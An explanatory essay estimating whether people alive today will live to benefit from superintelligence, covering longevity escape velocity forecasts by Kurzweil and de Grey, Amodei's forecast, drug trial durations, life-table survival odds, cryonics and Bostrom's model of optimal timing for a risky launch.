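Cures for particular diseases would probably come first, because doctors can already tell when a tumour has shrunk or an infection has gone. They would add less life than most people expect, though. In rich countries, an adult's yearly chance of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age. If a cure prevents a fraction c of deaths at every age, it improves a person's chances as much as being younger by

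8 × log₂(1/(1 − c)) years.

Preventing a quarter of all deaths, which is about what a complete cure for cancer would do, would add 3.3 years to life expectancy, and preventing half would add eight. The gains are limited because an 80-year-old whose cancer is cured still has an 80-year-old heart and brain.

Slower ageing would make the chance of dying rise more gradually from the day treatment starts, so it would help the young most. If a treatment halved the speed of ageing, then by the same rule a 60-year-old with a 1 percent chance of dying this year would typically live about ten years longer, and a 30-year-old about 35 years longer.

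Old people need rejuvenation, which would repair damage that has already built up. This is probably harder than preventing the damage. Amodei, for example, expects AI to make Alzheimer's disease preventable but thinks the damage in people who already have it may be very difficult to reverse.

Material abundance depends on factories, power stations and robots rather than on biology. Kurzweil (2006), in *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion*, predicted inexpensive tabletop machines that could make nearly everything people need, and enough clean energy for everyone by the late 2020s. Solar power has grown enormously since then but still supplies only a small share of the world's energy. Amodei's "dream scenario" is for developing economies to grow by 20 percent a year. He puts output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States.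 At 20 percent a year, sub-Saharan Africa would take 20 years to reach that US figure, and at 10 percent it would take 38.

### Longevity escape velocity

People could live much longer without a perfect treatment if medicine reaches longevity escape velocity, the point at which it adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Suppose a person has 20 years left, and medical progress adds 0.3 years in the first calendar year, 0.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third. Their remaining life expectancy falls to 19.3 years, then to 19.1, and rises back to 19.3 in the third year, when medicine passes escape velocity.

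| Calendar year | Years left at the start | Used up | Added by medicine | Years left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 1 | 0.3 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 19.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 19.1 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 1 | 1.2 | 19.3 |

This person reaches escape velocity in the third year, when the number of years left starts to rise. If each rate lasts a decade instead of a year, the number falls from 20 to 13, then to 11, and then rises back to 13. Someone who starts with only six years left loses 0.7 a year and has none left after about eight and a half years, before the faster progress begins.

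Life expectancy is an average, so people could still die at any time. Even if nobody aged beyond 20, accidents and other causes of death would limit the average lifespan, perhaps to around 1,400 years.

The biomedical gerontologist Aubrey de Grey popularized the idea. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), he imagines treatments that make 60-year-olds biologically 40. Twenty years later they are biologically 60 again, but more of their damage is now of kinds the original treatments can't repair. Repeating those treatments might gain them only ten years, and the next attempt would gain even less. But researchers have had twenty years to improve the treatments. De Grey calculates that the amount of damage beyond repair has to halve roughly every 40 years at first, and more slowly after that.

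He argues from the history of technology that researchers could keep up this pace. People failed to build a working aeroplane for centuries, but Concorde flew only 66 years after the Wright brothers succeeded. That much supports him, but airlines have since retired Concorde, and passengers now fly more slowly than they could in 1976. Progress can stall after the first breakthrough when the next step costs too much, and ageing research hasn't had its first breakthrough yet.

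Kurzweil thinks medicine is already a third of the way to escape velocity. "So you lose a year, you get back four months," he said in a 2024 talk quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025). Life expectancy at birth rose at about the same rate in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75 years by Amodei's figures, or 0.35 years (about four months) per year.

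But much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, which does nothing for someone who is already 65. The average American of 65 had about 12 years left in 1900 and about 18 in 2000, a gain of roughly three weeks per year. Kurzweil says people who are diligent about their health can get back at most four months a year. Diligence may well give them more years to begin with, but it's less clear why it would make medical progress add so much more time each year. If three weeks is closer to the truth, progress has to become about 17 times faster, not three times, to reach escape velocity.

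### Forecasts and missed dates

Kurzweil has changed his date for escape velocity several times. In Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that "15 years from now", which would have been 2024, medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. A book chapter also called *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him giving 2029 at a festival in 2024. A few months later, an extract from his new book, *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan* (Kurzweil, 2024), gave "around 2030" for the most diligent and informed people. In a March 2025 speech he said 2032, and Ynetnews reports that at 78 he still gives about 2032.

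In 2007, de Grey expected researchers to have treatments for ageing in mice in "a decade or so", and in humans perhaps a decade or two after that. The mouse treatments were meant to triple the remaining life of two-year-old mice, which nobody had managed by 2017. In Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the Dawn of the Era of Human Rejuvenation* (2019), he gave a 50 percent chance of reaching escape velocity in humans "by 2035 or so". *People Over 40 Have 50-50 Chance of Never Dying of Aging* reports a later interview in which he moved the date to the late 2030s.

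| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Escape velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 2024 (missed) |
| Kurzweil | Early 2024 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Mid-2024 | About 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2025 and 2026 | About 2032 |
| De Grey | 2019 | Even odds by about 2035 |
| De Grey | After 2019 | Late 2030s |

Kurzweil's date moved eight years later between 2009 and 2026, so he has been too optimistic, but the wait still shrank from fifteen years to six. Both men would probably live to see their own dates, as the Maes-Garreau law predicts. In Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, de Grey calls the timing "extraordinarily speculative" and says that nobody has the faintest idea how long it will take.

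### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei bases his forecast on what AI might do for research in general. He predicts that "powerful AI" would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after it arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Millions of copies could run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and they could direct laboratory work by controlling robots or instructing people.

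He rejects the idea that enough intelligence would transform the world within days, and lists five things that would hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
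- **Human constraints.** These include laws, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. Perhaps one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. He concludes that more talent could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold, but doubts that a hundredfold speedup is possible, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

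If major discoveries drive half of all progress and only they speed up tenfold, progress overall would be 5.5 times faster, and 50 to 100 years of progress would take 9 to 18 years. Amodei would answer that the other half mostly follows from the major discoveries. That may be true of laboratory methods, but it is harder to believe of hospitals.

Amodei's predictions also vary in how well past trends support them. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. A century at that rate would cut them by 87 percent, close to the 95 percent he considers possible. His prediction that lifespans will double to about 150 is much bolder. He calls it "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but acknowledges that slowing ageing would require different methods from preventing early deaths. By the eight-year rule, adding 75 years by curing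 diseases alone would mean preventing more than 99.8 percent of deaths at every age. And if 65-year-olds now gain three weeks of life expectancy a year, a tenfold speedup would add only about 0.6 years per year, short of the one year per year needed for escape velocity. Reaching 150 therefore requires treatments for ageing itself. Amodei mentions drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, but says there is no guarantee that escape velocity is biologically possible.

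By late 2026 there was little evidence for or against Amodei's forecast, because the period it covers had probably not begun. The best models still lacked the judgement his virtual biologists would need to choose which ideas to pursue. AI had nonetheless become very useful in the early stages of research. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. AI also helped to design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity improved over twelve weeks in those who took the highest dose and declined slightly in those who took a placebo. That is encouraging, but such a small and short trial can't show that a drug helps people live longer.

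### The case for a long wait

In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in the countries where people live longest. They found that average life expectancy rose but maximum lifespan did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). The gains in life expectancy were also slowing. They estimated that at most 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100, according to *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, a German summary from sportärztezeitung.

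TIME (2024) reports that Olshansky predicted this slowdown in 1990, which makes his record on this question better than Kurzweil's. He and his colleagues consider radical life extension implausible this century, but only if medicine cannot substantially slow ageing. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* replies that companies and researchers are now trying to slow it, though it acknowledges that no such treatment is in widespread use. The data from 1990 to 2019 therefore show the limits of treating one disease at a time, but provide little evidence about what a superintelligence might achieve.

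Another objection is that biology lacks the plentiful data and fast feedback that made language models successful. Developers trained those models on billions of examples of human writing, and people could judge the results in seconds. No comparable dataset describes how human bodies work in molecular detail across different ages, genes and illnesses. Feedback is also very slow, because a treatment's side effects can take years or decades to appear. Optimists reply that machines could run huge numbers of experiments on human tissue and short-lived animals. These experiments would help rule out bad ideas quickly, but many treatments that work in mice fail in people, so the promising ones would still need human trials.

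### How long do trials take?

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests its safety in a small group and usually takes one to two years. Phase 2 takes two to three years and looks for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, which takes another three or four years. Regulators then need about a year to review the results. Trials and review together take roughly seven to ten years, after several years of laboratory work. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail.

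Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. This is easy to check for a trial that counts deaths. Suppose half of the participants get the treatment, and it multiplies their death rate by r. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, researchers have to wait for about

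31.4/(ln r)²

deaths. If r is 0.8, that is 630 deaths, and if r is 0.5, only 65. The table shows how long this takes with 10,000 people aged 65, assuming that 1.5 percent of untreated people die in the first year and that this rate doubles every eight years.

| Treatment | Effect on the death rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak drug | 10 percent lower from the start | 13 years |
| Better drug | 20 percent lower from the start | 4 years |
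| Ageing at half speed | Unchanged at first, 29 percent lower after eight years | 7 years |
| Rejuvenation by eight years | 50 percent lower from the start | 7 months |

Slower ageing is hard to prove because people who will age more slowly start the trial with the same bodies as everyone else. Testing younger people takes longer still, because their death rate is far lower. With 40-year-olds, even a drug that cuts deaths by 20 percent would need a trial of about 18 years. Rejuvenation is probably harder to invent, but its effects would show up much sooner, so once it existed, people might not have to wait longer for it than for a drug that slows ageing.

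Seven months also wouldn't show whether the treatment causes cancer ten years later. And someone has to organise and pay for the trial. Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* points out that a few hundred people already experiment on themselves with rapamycin, a drug some hope will slow ageing, but that there is no good evidence about its effect on human lifespan. It warns that decades could pass without any at the present pace.

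### Ways to shorten the wait

Researchers could use a surrogate measure, something they can measure now that predicts a later outcome. A blood test that reliably measured biological age might show within months whether a treatment slows ageing. Amodei guesses that this may be the most important missing tool. But the measure has to remain reliable when people design treatments to improve it. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. When researchers later ran a large trial, more people died on the drugs than on a placebo. To validate a measure of ageing, researchers have to follow people until many have died, although stored blood from older studies could save much of that time.

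Kurzweil hopes to replace many human trials with simulations. In his 2024 book extract, he predicts that by the end of the 2020s simulators will produce some key data on safety and effectiveness in hours. They could cover far more patients than a real trial, including people with unusual combinations of illnesses. He acknowledges that a simulation might miss something and lead people to believe a harmful drug is safe. Simulators also need detailed data about human bodies that biologists lack, so they will probably help researchers choose which drugs to test long before regulators accept them as a substitute for human trials.

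Regulators could also move faster. Amodei thinks they could have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months rather than nine, and that about a year from start to finish is realistic for a drug that works very well. But the vaccines were an unusually easy case. Many people were catching the disease, so trials could show a large benefit within months, and governments treated the delay as an emergency. Governments have never treated ageing as an emergency, although about a hundred thousand people a day die of causes related to it.

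### From the first patient to everyone else

HIV treatment shows how slowly an effective therapy can spread. Drug combinations that control the virus became available in rich countries in 1996 and at first cost more than $10,000 a year. Generic manufacturers eventually brought the price below $100, but only about a quarter of people with HIV worldwide were receiving treatment in 2010. Treatment took about 20 years to reach half of people with HIV and more than 25 to reach three quarters.

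Amodei thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. That is two to four times as fast as HIV treatment spread worldwide, despite a large international effort to pay for it. He expects AI to improve the logistics, and some treatments, such as a one-time vaccine, would be much easier to deliver than daily pills that require clinic visits every few months for life. But some people will refuse new treatments, and he doesn't think it would be right to force them.

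Kurzweil compares life extension with mobile phones, which only the wealthy could afford thirty years before he wrote and which billions of people now own. The comparison suggests that prices would fall, but a 70-year-old might not live long enough to benefit if that took thirty years. The comparison also suits a pill better than a treatment that requires surgeons or a hospital stay. De Grey expects rejuvenation to be expensive at first and to go mainly to people in wealthy countries.

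### Three possible delays

The stages of this process give a rough estimate of the delay between superintelligence and a treatment that adds many healthy years to ordinary people's lives in a rich country. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Stage | Short delay | Middle delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a treatment | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
| Trials and approval | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
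| Reaching ordinary patients | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
| Total | 3 years | 12 years | 35 years |

The short delay assumes that one of the first few treatments works so well that a trial can prove it within months, and that governments approve and pay for it as urgently as they did for COVID-19 vaccines. This is much easier to imagine for a few diseases than for ageing.

The middle delay is twelve years, as in the first worked example. It assumes that research moves at the faster end of Amodei's forecast, that a large trial must run for about four years, that regulators accept its results quickly, and that insurers or public health systems cover the treatment soon afterwards.

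In the long-delay scenario, ageing has many causes that researchers have to tackle one after another, and no surrogate measure is reliable enough to replace counting deaths. The treatment is also difficult to deliver, so hospitals need years to train staff and build capacity. Judging by HIV treatment, people in countries that get new medicines late may have to wait another ten to twenty years beyond any of these totals.

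## Who would still be alive

Whether a person will live to see a singularity is the easiest of the five conditions to estimate, because governments keep careful records of deaths. The calculation requires a life table, a date for the arrival of human-level machine intelligence, and the length of the delay before its benefits follow.

### How to read a life table

A life table starts with an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns and gives the number still alive at each later age. The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* also gives the mortality hazard at each age, meaning the chance of dying within a year. In the current version, which uses death rates from 2023, the hazard for men is 1.1 percent at age 60, 5.6 percent at 80 and 37 percent at 100.

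The chance of living from one age to another is the number of survivors at the later age divided by the number at the earlier one. Someone who is 60 in 2026 will be 84 in 2050. Of 100,000 newborn boys, 84,544 reach 60 and 38,760 reach 84, so a 60-year-old man's chance of living to 2050 is 38,760/84,544, or 46 percent. For a woman the same age, it is 52,857/91,080, or 58 percent.

Bye, Morgan and Morris (2026), in *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65*, explain how to combine the two. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so the male numbers get a weight of 1.05:

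(1.05 × 38,760 + 52,857) / (1.05 × 84,544 + 91,080) = 93,555 / 179,851 = 0.52.

An American aged 60 has about a 52 percent chance of being alive in 2050 if death rates stay at 2023 levels.

### Period and cohort tables

The table above is a period table, which applies the death rates of a single year to a whole lifetime. It gives today's 60-year-old the same chance of dying at 84 that an 84-year-old had in 2023, although this person won't be 84 until 2050. The Social Security Administration's *Cohort Life Tables* page explains that a cohort table follows people born in the same year and uses the death rates of the years in which they reach each age. For future years, those rates have to be projections.

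A period table assumes that one year's death rates will last, so it understates survival if medicine keeps improving. The difference was especially large in 2021, when the pandemic pushed US life expectancy at birth down to 76.3 years on a period basis. Bye and colleagues give 83.9 years on a cohort basis for babies born that year.

Estimated life expectancy at birth for 2026 is 78.9 years on a period basis and 84.3 on a cohort basis. The gap is much smaller at age 65, with 19.7 remaining years on a period basis and 20.5 on a cohort basis, because older people have less time to benefit from gradual progress.

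The size of the correction depends on how fast death rates fall. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that age-adjusted death rates will fall by an average of 0.73 percent a year until 2100. Its alternative projections are 0.25 percent for a slower decline and 1.28 percent for a faster one. If the death rate at every age falls by 0.7 percent a year from 2023, the 60-year-old's chance of reaching 2050 rises from 52 to 56 percent. The chance is about 54 percent with the slower decline and about 60 percent with the faster one.

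These projections come from past trends, so they leave out anything a superintelligence might do. They also show how little ordinary medical progress can do for someone already 60.

### Survival to three dates

The next table uses three dates from earlier sections. Demis Hassabis named 2028 as a possible year for AGI, AI researchers in the latest survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2042, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their median for AGI, assuming it comes this century. The rows with a delay add 10 or 20 years for the benefits to reach people.

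All the percentages come from the 2023 period table, with men and women combined.

| Machines arrive | Delay | Year of benefits | Age 20 now | Age 40 now | Age 60 now | Age 80 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | None | 2028 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 2028 | 10 years | 2038 | 99% | 96% | 84% | 31% |
| 2028 | 20 years | 2048 | 97% | 90% | 59% | 1% |
| 2042 | None | 2042 | 98% | 94% | 76% | 13% |
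| 2042 | 10 years | 2052 | 95% | 85% | 44% | 0.2% |
| 2042 | 20 years | 2062 | 91% | 70% | 8% | About 0 |
| 2050 | None | 2050 | 96% | 88% | 52% | 0.5% |
| 2050 | 10 years | 2060 | 92% | 74% | 14% | About 0 |
| 2050 | 20 years | 2070 | 85% | 48% | 0.3% | About 0 |

Falling death rates would raise these figures by at most about nine points. The largest increase is for someone who is 40 today, whose chance of being alive in 2070 rises from 48 to about 56 percent.

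A 20-year-old will probably be alive in every row, so their prospects depend almost entirely on the other four conditions. An 80-year-old will probably not live to see the benefits if they take ten years to follow, even if the machines arrive in 2028. The delay in medicine matters most for the 60-year-old. If machines arrive in 2042, a 20-year delay cuts this person's chance of still being alive from 76 percent to 8 percent.

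The invented survival chances in the first worked example are close to those in the life table. The example gave a 45-year-old a 0.6 chance of being alive in 2060 and a 0.3 chance in 2070, and the life table gives 0.63 and 0.30.

Few people are average, though. If S is the average chance of surviving to some date, and a person's mortality hazard is always m times the average, that person's chance is roughly

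S^m.

A 60-year-old with half the average death rate has a 72 percent chance of reaching 2050, because the average chance is 52 percent and 0.52^0.5 is 0.72. With twice the average death rate, the chance is 27 percent. If AI helped to halve death rates at every age, starting now, the average 60-year-old's chance would also rise to 72 percent, even without any treatment for ageing.

### Replacing one date with a distribution

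The next table uses a probability distribution over arrival dates instead of a single date. The probabilities are illustrative. The median arrival date is 2042, and the 20 percent for "not this century" matches the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Machines arrive | Weight | Age 20 now | Age 40 now | Age 60 now | Age 80 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.15 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% | 90% |
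| 2034 | 0.20 | 99% | 98% | 91% | 55% |
| 2042 | 0.20 | 98% | 94% | 76% | 13% |
| 2050 | 0.15 | 96% | 88% | 52% | 0.5% |
| 2070 | 0.10 | 85% | 48% | 0.3% | About 0 |
| Not this century | 0.20 | – | – | – | – |

The chance of living to see the machines is the weighted average of the chances of survival. For the 80-year-old it is

0.15 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.13 + 0.15 × 0.005 = 0.27.

The last two rows add nothing. That is twice the 13 percent chance of surviving to the median date, and half of it comes from the 15 percent weight on 2028. (Counting "not this century" as zero is slightly unfair to the 20-year-old, who has about a 12 percent chance of reaching 2100.)

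The next table compares the two methods for each age and delay. The "median" columns give the chance of surviving to 2042 plus the delay, and the "weighted" columns use all the dates.

| Age now | Median, no delay | Weighted, no delay | Median, 10 years | Weighted, 10 years | Median, 20 years | Weighted, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 77% | 95% | 74% | 91% | 69% |
| 40 | 94% | 71% | 85% | 62% | 70% | 51% |
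| 60 | 76% | 56% | 44% | 38% | 8% | 18% |
| 80 | 13% | 27% | 0.2% | 6% | About 0 | 0.2% |

Using the median date overstates young people's chances because it ignores the possibility that human-level machine intelligence never arrives. With these weights, a 20-year-old's chance of living to see it can't exceed 80 percent, however healthy they are. The median date understates old people's chances, as it did for the 65-year-old in the earlier example. With a ten-year delay, the 80-year-old's weighted chance is about 40 times the chance calculated from the median date.

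For an old person, the chance of arrival before 2035 therefore matters much more than whether the median is 2042 or 2050. Moving five percentage points of probability from 2050 to 2028 would raise the 80-year-old's chance of living to see human-level machine intelligence by about 4.5 points, but the 20-year-old's by only about 0.2 points.

These figures give only the chance of being alive. Benefiting also requires an intelligence explosion, a good outcome and access to the benefits. If those three conditions have the probabilities invented for the first worked example (0.5, 0.6 and 0.7), the 40-year-old's 62 percent chance of being alive becomes a 13 percent chance of benefiting, and the 80-year-old's 6 percent becomes about 1 percent. The weighted average also treats a person's survival as unrelated to the arrival date, although a major war could both delay the machines and kill the person.

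### Rich and poor countries

Death rates in much of the world are higher than in the United States. Suppose the mortality hazard in a poor country is twice the American one at every age, which is probably still too low for a country such as Chad. By the formula above, the chance of surviving to a given year is then the square of the American chance. New treatments may also reach poor countries later, as they did for HIV. The table assumes that human-level machine intelligence arrives in 2042 and that its benefits take 10 years to reach Americans and 20 to reach people in the poor country.

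| Age now | United States, 2052 | Poor country, 2052 | Poor country, 2062 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 91% | 84% |
| 40 | 85% | 73% | 49% |
| 60 | 44% | 20% | Under 1% |

For a 40-year-old in a poor country, higher death rates take 12 percentage points off the chance of surviving until treatments arrive, and the extra ten-year wait takes off another 24. Getting treatments to poor countries sooner would therefore help this person more than having American death rates during the first ten years.

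But people in poor countries are also much younger. Inter Press Service reports, from UN data, that the median age is 16 or lower in Chad, Niger and Somalia, and about 50 in Italy and Japan. A 16-year-old facing twice the American death rates has an 88 percent chance of being alive in 2060, while a 50-year-old facing American death rates has a 49 percent chance. Italians live longer than Americans, so the second figure is too low for Italy, but not by enough to close the gap. A typical person in Chad is therefore more likely to be alive in 2060 than a typical Italian, despite a higher risk of death at any given age.

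### How much of today's world population would remain?

For the whole world, a simpler method is to subtract everyone born after 2026 from the projected population at each date. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives UN-based figures of 8.30 billion people in July 2026 and just over 9 billion by 2037. The Population Institute (2025) gives the UN projection for 2050 as 9.6 billion.

The number born since comes from Liu (2024), in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, who summarises UN projections by age. In 2050 there will be 3,251 million people under 25, or about 130 million for each year of age. Using that number throughout, and interpolating the total for 2042, gives these estimates:

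| Year | World population | Born since mid-2026 | Already alive in 2026 | Share of today's population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 8.44 billion | 0.26 billion | 8.18 billion | 98–99% |
| 2042 | 9.23 billion | 2.08 billion | 7.15 billion | 86% |
| 2050 | 9.6 billion | 3.12 billion | 6.48 billion | 78% |

Most people now living would live to see human-level machines even if they didn't arrive until 2050, but about 1.8 billion would not. Unlike the American period table, these figures already account for some medical progress. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that world life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054.

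Subtracting population growth from births gives an estimate of annual deaths. The same publication says mothers under 18 had 4.7 million babies in 2024, about 3.5 percent of the total, which implies roughly 134 million births. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) puts the growth in world population at 69 million in the year to October 2025. The difference is about 65 million deaths a year, or nearly 180,000 a day, though rounding could make the annual figure wrong by a few million.

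Annual deaths will rise as the population ages. The table implies that an average of about 72 million people now living will die each year from 2026 to 2042, and about 84 million each year from 2042 to 2050. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or later by the late 2050s, compared with 17 percent in 1995. A treatment that worked only for younger people would therefore miss a growing share of deaths.

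### Cryonics

Some people who expect to die too early hope to have their bodies or brains preserved after legal death until future technology can revive them. Preservation by extreme cold is called cryonics. According to epocrates' *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026), several hundred people have undergone some form of preservation and thousands more have signed up. Smithsonian Magazine's *200 Frozen Heads and Bodies Await Revival at This Arizona Cryonics Facility* reports that the provider Alcor charges at least $200,000 for a body and $80,000 for a brain, and that there is no evidence that human cryopreservation works. Whether it could work depends largely on whether it preserves the structures that hold memories and personality. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses a 2026 preprint in which researchers could identify synapses, the connections between brain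 cells, in vitrified tissue (cooled to a glassy state to avoid ice). But the tissue had shrunk severely, which might hide other damage, and the researchers examined rehydrated human samples only with a light microscope, which shows much less detail. Even well-preserved patients would still have to be revived. *Refactoring cryonics as structural brain preservation* discusses two hypothetical methods, repair by molecular machines and running a copy of the brain on a computer. The Cryonics Society, an advocacy group, reports that doctors in one survey gave a median estimate of a 25.5 percent chance that preservation could retain enough for revival. That estimate is an opinion about technology nobody has built, and it doesn't account for whether the provider will stay in business or whether anyone will later choose to revive its patients.

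## Does earlier arrival help people alive today?

If superintelligence arrives earlier, more of the people alive today will see it, but developers will have less time to make it safe. Someone who wants to live as long as possible therefore has to weigh the risk of dying before it arrives against the risk of being killed by a superintelligence that developers didn't have time to make safe.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses a calculation to address this question. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not be born, depending on what happens now. Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because a patient who refuses the operation also dies, only later. He prefers this comparison to Russian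 roulette, which critics of AI development sometimes use.

### Now or never

In the simplest version, people can launch superintelligence immediately or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

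(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 97 percent.

This limit is so high because 1,400 years is much longer than 40. If success raised the 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Even 60 years may be too many if the superintelligence cures diseases without slowing ageing. By the rule given earlier for rich countries, preventing half of all deaths would add about eight years to the 40, making the limit 17 percent.

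A better life after the launch also justifies more risk. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, the 60-year limit on acceptable risk rises from 33 to 67 percent. If each is ten times as good, it rises to 93 percent.

### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make the machines safer. Let m0 be the mortality hazard before launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent a year) and m1 the hazard after a successful launch (1/1,400, or 0.07 percent a year). The risk p that a launch kills everyone starts at p0, and safety research reduces it at a rate k, so after t years it is p0 × e^(−kt).

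A successful launch is worth 1/m1 years of life, so launching today is worth (1 − p)/m1. Waiting has two benefits and one cost, measured here in years of life per year of waiting:

- The person lives through the year, which is worth 1.
- The risk falls by kp, which is worth kp/m1.
- The person may die before the launch, which costs m0(1 − p)/m1.

Waiting pays as long as the first two add up to more than the third. Multiplying everything by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives

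p > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k).

For example, if the risk is 50 percent and k is 0.1, waiting a year gains 71 years of life expectancy and loses 17.5. As the risk falls, each further year of waiting removes less of it, and the person has more to lose by dying before the launch. The gain and loss are equal when the risk reaches 19 percent, which takes (1/k) × ln(p0/0.19), or about nine and a half years.

| Wait (k = 0.1) | Chance of living to the launch | Risk at launch | Life expectancy from today |
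|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 88% | 30% | 866 years |
| 9.5 years | 79% | 19% | 899 years |
| 20 years | 61% | 7% | 807 years |
| 30 years | 47% | 2% | 666 years |

Waiting 30 years removes nearly all the risk from the launch, but in this model it is worse than launching today because more than half the people die during the wait.

The best wait depends on how fast safety research progresses and on how much longer people would live. The table again starts from a 50 percent risk.

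| k | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait | Best wait if success gives only 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None | 74 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 20 years |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4.8 years | 7 years |

The waits are short if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and also if it is very fast, because the work is soon done. The last column shows how much these short waits depend on a successful launch defeating ageing.

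Bostrom's Appendix A gives the same formula. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show 9.4 and 3.9 years for progress of 10 and 50 percent a year because progress there means the share of the risk that research removes each year. Removing half the risk in a year corresponds to a k of 0.69. The entry for a 95 percent risk and progress of 1 percent a year appears to be an error. It is 14.3 years, the same as the cell beside it, but the formula gives 31.4.

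The model also assumes that people benefit as soon as the launch succeeds, but this makes little difference to the best launch date for the average person. If treatments took twelve years to reach people, a successful launch would be worth about 1,050 years instead of 1,400. That reduction would be the same whenever the launch happened, so the best wait would still be about nine and a half years.

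### The model's death rate

A constant hazard of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Only about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. By the estimates in the previous section, 78 percent of today's population will still be alive in 2050, compared with only 55 percent under a constant 2.5 percent hazard.

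The model therefore overstates the deaths from a short delay by a factor of about three. Those population estimates imply that people now living die at a rate of about 0.8 percent a year today and 1.2 percent in the 2040s. Using these rates in the stopping rule, with k at 0.1 and an initial risk of 50 percent, lengthens the best wait from nine and a half years to about sixteen and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 10 percent.

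This weakens Bostrom's case for hurrying but doesn't overturn it. Sixteen years is still far from "never", and if safety research reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year, many people would still die during a long wait that adds little safety.

### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then changes how he values outcomes, first by discounting future years by 3 percent a year, so that a year of life a century from now counts about 5 percent as much as one today. A 1,400-year life then counts as about 33 of today's years, and a 40-year life as 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never from 97 to 44 percent.

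Bostrom next assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and finally that extra years become less valuable the more a person already has. He models this decline with a curve from health economics. Someone with these preferences would gamble between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately only if the chance of success were at least 60 percent. Bostrom notes that few people would accept an even chance.

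The next table gives his results for an initial risk of 50 percent. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What counts | Safety progress of 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Later life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

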